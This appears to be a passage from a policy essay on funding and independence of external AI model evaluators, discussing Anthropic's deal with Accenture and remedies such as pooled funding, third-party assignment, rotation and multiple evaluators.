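On 18 September, the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models are aligned. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Spread evenly, that would be $200 million a year each, nearly three times the total METR raised in the six months to August.

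Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so it seems to have the kind of "other significant commercial business" that the Forum's letter rules out. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's fees, but its operational independence would be harder to claim if its programmers rely on Claude Code.

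Some of the complaints about METR don't apply to commercial firms, which can recruit in large numbers and don't depend on donors connected to effective altruism. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and omit other things, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. But consulting firms want repeat business, and Accenture makes money by helping companies and governments adopt AI. A frightening report about Claude could make those customers hesitate to adopt it.

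### What each remedy would repair

Pooled funding would fix evaluators' financial dependence on the individual companies they evaluate. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in the first contributors. Suppose five companies each pay $20 million a year. If one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses 20% of its income, whereas an evaluator that the company paid directly might lose all of its income. Compulsory payments would remove even the threat of leaving. But the Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own industry body, so it should not decide which evaluators get the money. Pooled funding also wouldn't give evaluators more access or change their personal ties.

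**Assignment by a third body** would go further, because an evaluator would no longer need to please a company to get the next job. It would also ease METR's worry that it could lose access elsewhere if it criticised redactions. The body could set the questions as well. If AI companies had to accept whoever the body sent, they couldn't choose a more agreeable evaluator, just as a bank can't choose a more agreeable examiner. But the body's own choices could be biased. Officials who dislike effective altruism could exclude METR for its connections to the movement, and officials close to a company could send it a gentle evaluator. The evaluator would also have no power to stop a release unless a law or contract gave it one.

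Rotating evaluators would limit the friendships that develop when people share an office for years. An evaluator who is due to leave also has less to gain by being agreeable. But each new team has to learn how the company works, and because few organisations are qualified, the same ones would soon return. Replacing individuals but keeping the same organisation, as accounting firms do with lead partners, would preserve more knowledge. Neither approach helps much if the replacement comes from the same social circle or hopes to work for the company later. A one-year ban on taking a job at the company would address the second problem more directly, though it might make recruitment harder.

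**Several evaluators per company** would make it harder for one team's bias or one narrow set of questions to determine what the public learns. OpenAI has agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them as credible choices despite their limited access. Four evaluators give much less protection if each studies a different subject, because none of them checks another's conclusions. At least two should separately study the most important questions and publish any disagreement.

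The evaluators also need to differ from one another. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of going easy on a serious problem. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all three do so is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If half of each evaluator's 20% instead comes from something they all share, such as a common donor or group of friends, that chance rises to about 10%, so the second and third evaluators add much less protection. METR's weaknesses are mostly personal and social, while Accenture's are commercial, so a company gets a better check by admitting both than by admitting two organisations like METR or two like Accenture. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has another perspective because it has been attacked by another company's agents.
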